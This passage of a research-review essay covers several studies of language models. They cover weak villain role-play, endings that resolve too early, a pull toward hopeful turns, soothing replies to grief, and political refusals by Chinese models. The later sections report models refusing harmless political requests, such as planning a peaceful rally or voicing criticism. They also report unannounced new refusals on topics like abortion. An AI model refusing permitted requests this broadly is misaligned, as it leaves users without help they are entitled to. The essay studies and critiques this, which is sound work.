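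The drop in each model's score from paragons to villains is more informative than its rank, because some models are worse at role-play in general. Yi and colleagues report the drops for seven models with extended reasoning switched off. Claude Opus 4.1 had the largest, at 0.75 points, but Grok 4 Fast dropped by 0.72 and Qwen3-Max by 0.71. GLM-4.5 had the smallest, at 0.46. These results are compatible with the safety explanation but give it little support.

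The researchers also found that characters with negative traits lost more points on average than characters with positive ones (3.41 compared with 3.16). But loyal paragons lost 3.43, about as much as manipulative egoists (3.42), and loyal villains lost 3.74. Safety training is an unlikely reason for a model to struggle with loyalty. However, these averages cover everything that went wrong with a character, so both loyal and manipulative characters may have lost points for reasons unrelated to those traits. This makes the comparison weak evidence either way.

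Scarcity alone does not explain these results well. If only 2.6% of the characters in books are villains, a model would get little practice at writing them, so under the gap hypothesis the score should have dropped most sharply at the villains. But villains scored only 0.09 points lower than egoists, though they were about ten times rarer. Egoists scored half a point lower than paragons, though they were more common. The percentages describe one collection of scenes, not a pretraining corpus, so they don't refute the hypothesis.

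Extended reasoning did not help models play villains. In the models that offer it, the average villain score was 2.59 without reasoning and 2.57 with it. If the main problem were that egoists and villains are harder to play, one would expect reasoning to help, because a schemer wants one thing, says another, and has to keep track of what the listener believes.

The Olmo 3 checkpoints would be the obvious place to look for the cause. A researcher could show the base model a few sample performances to demonstrate the task, then give it and the later checkpoints the same 800 parts. If the base model played egoists about as well as paragons and the SFT version didn't, something in SFT would be responsible. Repeating SFT without the refusal examples would then show whether safety training was the cause.

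### How soon a story gives away its ending

For ambiguity in fiction, Sui, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Spoiler Alert*, measured how long a story keeps its ending uncertain. Their method, 100-Endings, stops after nearly every sentence between the first tenth of a story and its last lines. At each stop, a model called Qwen3-32B reads the story so far and predicts the ending 100 separate times. A smaller model compares each prediction with what actually happens. The share of predictions that fail is the "no-rate":

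no-rate = (predictions that don't match the real continuation) / 100.

Suppose the woman whose father has died is halfway through clearing his flat, and 90 of the 100 predictions have her finding some sign of forgiveness. The no-rate at that point is about 0.1 if she finds a letter and about 0.9 if she finds nothing and locks the door.

The researchers applied the method to stories from the three human collections that Li and colleagues also used, and to 320 stories by the ten models that ranked highest on EQ-Bench, a popular creative writing benchmark in which Claude Sonnet 4 scores each story from 0 to 100 using 22 criteria.

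| Stories | Average no-rate | No-rate in the last fifth | EQ-Bench score |
|---|---|---|---|
| *The New Yorker* | 0.765 | 0.607 | 78.6 |
| Writing workshops | 0.693 | 0.311 | 60.9 |
| StoryStar | 0.656 | 0.375 | 45.8 |
| Top ten models | 0.630 | 0.215 | 81.9 |

Averaged over their full length, the models' stories were only slightly more predictable than those by amateurs on StoryStar. The difference was much larger near the end. In the last fifth, about 79% of predictions were right for the models' stories, compared with 39% for stories from *The New Yorker*. The models' stories also lost suspense faster. When something made the ending harder to guess, they kept 23% of that peak uncertainty over the next ten stops, compared with about 52% for the *New Yorker* stories.

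Yet the rubric judge gave the models' stories higher scores than the *New Yorker* ones. Sui and colleagues note that none of the 22 criteria measures tension directly. Even on the eight closest to it, such as whether a story is unsurprising, GPT-5.2 scored 84 and the magazine 78. The lead is small and only 53 magazine stories were compared, so the safer conclusion is that the judge did not rate the professional stories higher. A developer who used such a judge to choose winning stories for training would have no reason to expect it to reward suspense.

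The *New Yorker* stories were more than twice as long on average as the models', and longer stories could be harder to predict. But among stories of similar length, the *New Yorker* stories still had the highest no-rate in the last fifth, and the models' stories had the lowest.

### What 100-Endings can miss

The method measures how long a question stays open, which is related to but different from whether the story ever answers it. A murder mystery that surprises every reader and then explains everything would have a high no-rate, although it leaves nothing ambiguous.

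The predictor is also a language model. If Qwen gives the letter in the drawer a high probability because models generally write such letters, it will predict other models' stories more easily than a human reader would. Sui and colleagues used Qwen only for measuring, so it never predicted its own stories. But the lighthouse study found that models from four organisations wrote nearly the same story, so using a different company's model may not reduce this bias much. Qwen may also have been trained on some of the *New Yorker* stories, which would create the opposite bias by making those endings easier to predict.

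A more specific problem is that the instructions Sui and colleagues print for the comparison step are more lenient than the strict standard they describe. They say vague thematic similarity is not enough for a match, but under the printed instructions a prediction matches if the emotional arc is right. The human annotators who checked the judge did receive strict instructions. Where two annotators agreed with each other, the judge matched them 68% of the time. It did worst late in the stories, where the annotators agreed most and the differences between models and magazine writers were largest.

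Five humanities scholars also rated the tension of six whole stories. Their ratings tended to rise with the no-rate, but with so few stories this could easily be chance (p = 0.156). Models wrote all six stories, so the study has no direct evidence that human readers find the *New Yorker* endings harder to foresee.

Sui and colleagues tried to change the pattern by having models extract seven structural steps from an admired literary story, turn these into a detailed plan for a new story, and then write it. The no-rate in the last fifth rose from 0.137 to 0.340 for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 0.329 to 0.443 for GPT-5.2. This improvement is uncertain, because in the small sample that people checked, replacing the judge's verdicts with human ones made the planned stories look more predictable than the unplanned ones. If the rise is real, the models can delay a resolution when they follow a plan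 that requires it, and their early endings are partly a habit. Both models still fell well short of 0.607, so a lack of skill may also contribute.

### Choosing a hopeful turn

Jung and colleagues tried to separate preference from skill by having models choose the ingredients of a story without writing it. They wrote 200 short instructions about events, characters, settings and style, shuffled them, and had six commercial models, including GPT-5 and versions of Claude, Gemini and Qwen, pick 20.

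The models picked instructions for a "positive" reorientation, roughly a turn for the better, about twice as often as their share of the list would predict. Picking from a list takes no storytelling skill, so this suggests the models lean toward hopeful developments even before they start writing. They also favoured broken chronology and dreamlike rooms, so their choices weren't conventional in every respect.

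A model could still be choosing what it expects to write well. To check, the researchers asked GPT-4.1 which instructions would make the best story and, separately, which would be easiest to carry out. It chose style instructions 11% less often when asked about ease, so it wasn't choosing them only because they seemed easy. The researchers don't report the same check for hopeful turns.

The study doesn't show whether models follow these preferences when they write. It also can't show where the preferences came from, since pretraining text, labellers and a developer's instructions could each have produced them.

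### Replies to grief

There is less evidence on pain, and some of it goes against the idea that models soften suffering more than people do. In *Incongruent Positivity*, Almajed and ALdayel collected 379 posts they called severe, from Reddit forums on grief and stress, and 366 milder Reddit posts asking for advice on relationships and other matters. They compared the top-ranked human reply to each post with a reply by Llama 3.2 1B, a very small Meta model. Annotators marked replies that dismissed the person's distress ("stop overthinking"), minimised it ("everyone goes through this") or offered unrealistic hope.

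On the severe posts, the model dismissed the person's feelings in 15.4% of its replies, compared with 7.0% of people's replies. It also minimised those feelings more often, in 33.0% of replies compared with 26.8%. On the milder posts, which were about dating problems, the result for minimising was reversed. Reddit users did it in 56.8% of replies and the model in 19.4%.

Even the result for severe posts is uncertain. The two annotators agreed well on the mild posts but poorly on the severe ones (0.31, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). The share of the model's replies to severe posts with no misplaced positivity is 20% in the paper's text but 51% in its chart. The text's four shares for which reply to severe posts gave more emotional relief add up to only about 84%, so some of the figures are probably in the wrong group. These problems make it unwise to rely on the claim that annotators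 preferred the replies humans wrote to grieving people.

Some of the difference between people and the model may be appropriate. People replying to severe posts often mentioned a similar experience of their own, which a model can't honestly do.

Almajed and ALdayel also fine-tuned two somewhat larger models on 1,047 supportive replies with strong emotional reactions, and separate copies on 1,047 replies with weak ones. Training on strong reactions led to more minimising, which appeared in 53% of one model's replies to severe posts. Training on weak reactions led to more answers with no misplaced positivity. If this holds up, a developer could teach a model to minimise grief by training it on warm, well-meant examples. An automatic classifier with rather low accuracy did the labelling, so the experiment needs repeating with human readers.

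These results are weak evidence about current commercial assistants, which are far larger, and OpenAI has since changed how ChatGPT replies to people in distress. Comforting a stranger is also a different task from describing pain. Sadness in Olmo 3's fiction, for instance, was slightly above the human level after post-training. A more direct test would have models and people summarise the same survivors' accounts of violence, then compare how many of the injuries and deaths each summary kept.

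### Political refusals and Chinese law

Refusals by Chinese models are a useful contrast because the government has written rules for what models may generate. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require providers to restrict content that threatens state power, national unity or social stability, according to *What a Model Refuses, a State Fears* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026). *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (Dai, Lurie and colleagues, 2025) mentions a further requirement that generated content reflect "core socialist values".

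Liu and colleagues gave ten models the same political requests, set in China, a foreign democracy or an invented place. They changed only the setting to separate the effect of these rules from general caution, which could also produce a high refusal rate. The Chinese-developed models were substantially more likely to refuse the version about China. General caution can't easily explain this difference, because the task is equally risky or harmless in every version.

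A second experiment varied the purpose of the requests. Earlier research on Chinese censorship had found that censors often left harsh criticism of the government online but removed posts that could help people gather. The models showed part of this pattern. They refused requests to help organise people more than requests to express opinions, even when the gathering was peaceful and supported the government. A model that had only learned to protect the government from criticism should have helped with a pro-government rally.

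Comparing a model's responses about real and invented countries helps separate an imposed rule from the effects of censored training text. A model trained on censored text might know little about protests in China, or might repeat the official account of them. But if it can plan a rally in an invented country and refuses to plan the same one in Beijing, a rule added after pretraining explains the refusal better than missing text does. Pretraining could still contribute if the text included examples of refusals on Chinese subjects.

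Liu and colleagues do not claim that regulation caused the pattern, because Chinese and American models also differ in their data, design and training. They also couldn't fully separate refusals learned by the model from those produced by a company's filters. But the difference between China and other settings also appeared in models whose weights anyone can download, so filters on a company's own website are unlikely to be the whole explanation.

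The models also refused some criticism that involved no organising, although they could tell criticism from organising when tested. Liu and colleagues suggest that a developer who faces penalties for allowing too much, but few for blocking too much, has more reason to make refusals broad than precise. So even where the law states an aim, one can't predict from its text exactly what a model will refuse.

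*Detection Is Cheap, Routing Is Learned* (2026) used a similar design with real events, pairing 32 sensitive prompts about China with Western parallels. For example, it paired the Tiananmen killings with the Kent State shootings, and Xinjiang with the internment of Japanese Americans. For 29 of the 32 pairs (91%), at least one Chinese model censored the prompt about China and answered the other. Because one model was enough for a pair to count, the 91% doesn't measure how often a typical Chinese model refuses. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash answered all 64 prompts neutrally, which makes it unlikely that the prompts about China were simply worded more provocatively.

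### The language of the prompt

If the cause is the training text, the language of the prompt should matter, because a question in Chinese draws more on what the model learned from Chinese text. *How China-Origin Vision-Language Models Move from Refusal to Reframing in State Alignment* (2026) tested this on nine models that accept both images and text, some from China and some from elsewhere. Over 21,708 trials, every model framed its answers more like the Chinese state when the prompt was in Chinese. The increase ranged from 3.2 to 26.3 percentage points. All nine models showed an increase whether Claude Opus 4.7 or GPT-5.5 judged the answers.

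The slant followed the language of the prompt in models from both groups, but refusals did not show the same pattern. Several models refused more often in English, and the overall refusal rate was slightly lower in Chinese.

The simplest explanation for the slant is the training text. Liu and colleagues cite Waight and colleagues, who found state-controlled media in training corpora and showed that exposure to it can make a model's answers more favourable to the institutions it promotes. A developer outside China could easily give its model this slant unintentionally by training on the Chinese web. The comparison between languages doesn't prove that the text is the cause, since a company might also deliberately adapt its model to Chinese-speaking users.

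An older test shows that refusal counts can be hard to interpret. *What Large Language Models Do Not Talk About* (2025) asked models about political figures in several languages. Claude and GPT models refused most often in Chinese, while two Chinese models, Qwen and DeepSeek, and the French company Mistral's model refused most often in Arabic. Some models from Chinese companies refused more questions about Chinese figures than about others, but Wenxiaoyan, a popular assistant in China, showed no clear pattern of this kind. Some of the "refusals" were replies that the model didn't know who the person was. A count that includes these confuses missing knowledge with censorship, which such a test is supposed to distinguish.

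### Repeating the same test every two weeks

A single test describes a model only on the day it is run. Dai and colleagues built AI Watchman, a system that repeats the same test every two weeks. They chose 421 social issues, 401 from the research topics of the Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, and 20 that are heavily censored on the Chinese web. They then collected 3,121 Wikipedia passages on these issues and asked GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and DeepSeek to repeat them, testing DeepSeek in both English and Chinese.

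Refusals were rare, ranging from 1.2% to 3.9% across models. GPT-5 refused less than GPT-4.1 on almost every subject, as OpenAI had said it would. DeepSeek often refused subjects that are sensitive in China, while OpenAI's models didn't.

The unannounced changes offer more clues about causes. In August 2025, GPT-4.1 began refusing far more passages related to Israel. In early September, GPT-5 began refusing passages on medication abortion, around the time Texas legislators passed a bill allowing lawsuits against people who send abortion drugs by post. Dai and colleagues present these coincidences as leads to investigate and don't claim that the events caused the changes.

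The timing makes a change in pretraining data an unlikely explanation, because a company doesn't normally repeat pretraining for a model already on sale. If a model with the same name starts refusing a subject from one fortnight to the next, the likelier causes are a new filter, a changed system prompt or additional post-training. The new refusals could still be accidental, since a company that adjusts a filter for one kind of content may block another kind by mistake.

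Repeating a Wikipedia article is a narrow task, and the audit can't detect an answer that is bland but complete. A model could repeat the article on abortion perfectly and still give an evasive reply to someone asking for an argument. Newer models have also replaced the ones tested, so the 2025 rates are now mainly of historical interest.

However, the method would suit fiction well. A researcher could ask the same model for the story about the dead father a thousand times every two weeks and count how many of the stories include a forgiving letter. If the share jumped from 40% to 60% between two rounds while the model's name stayed the same, a gap in the pretraining text would be a very unlikely cause.
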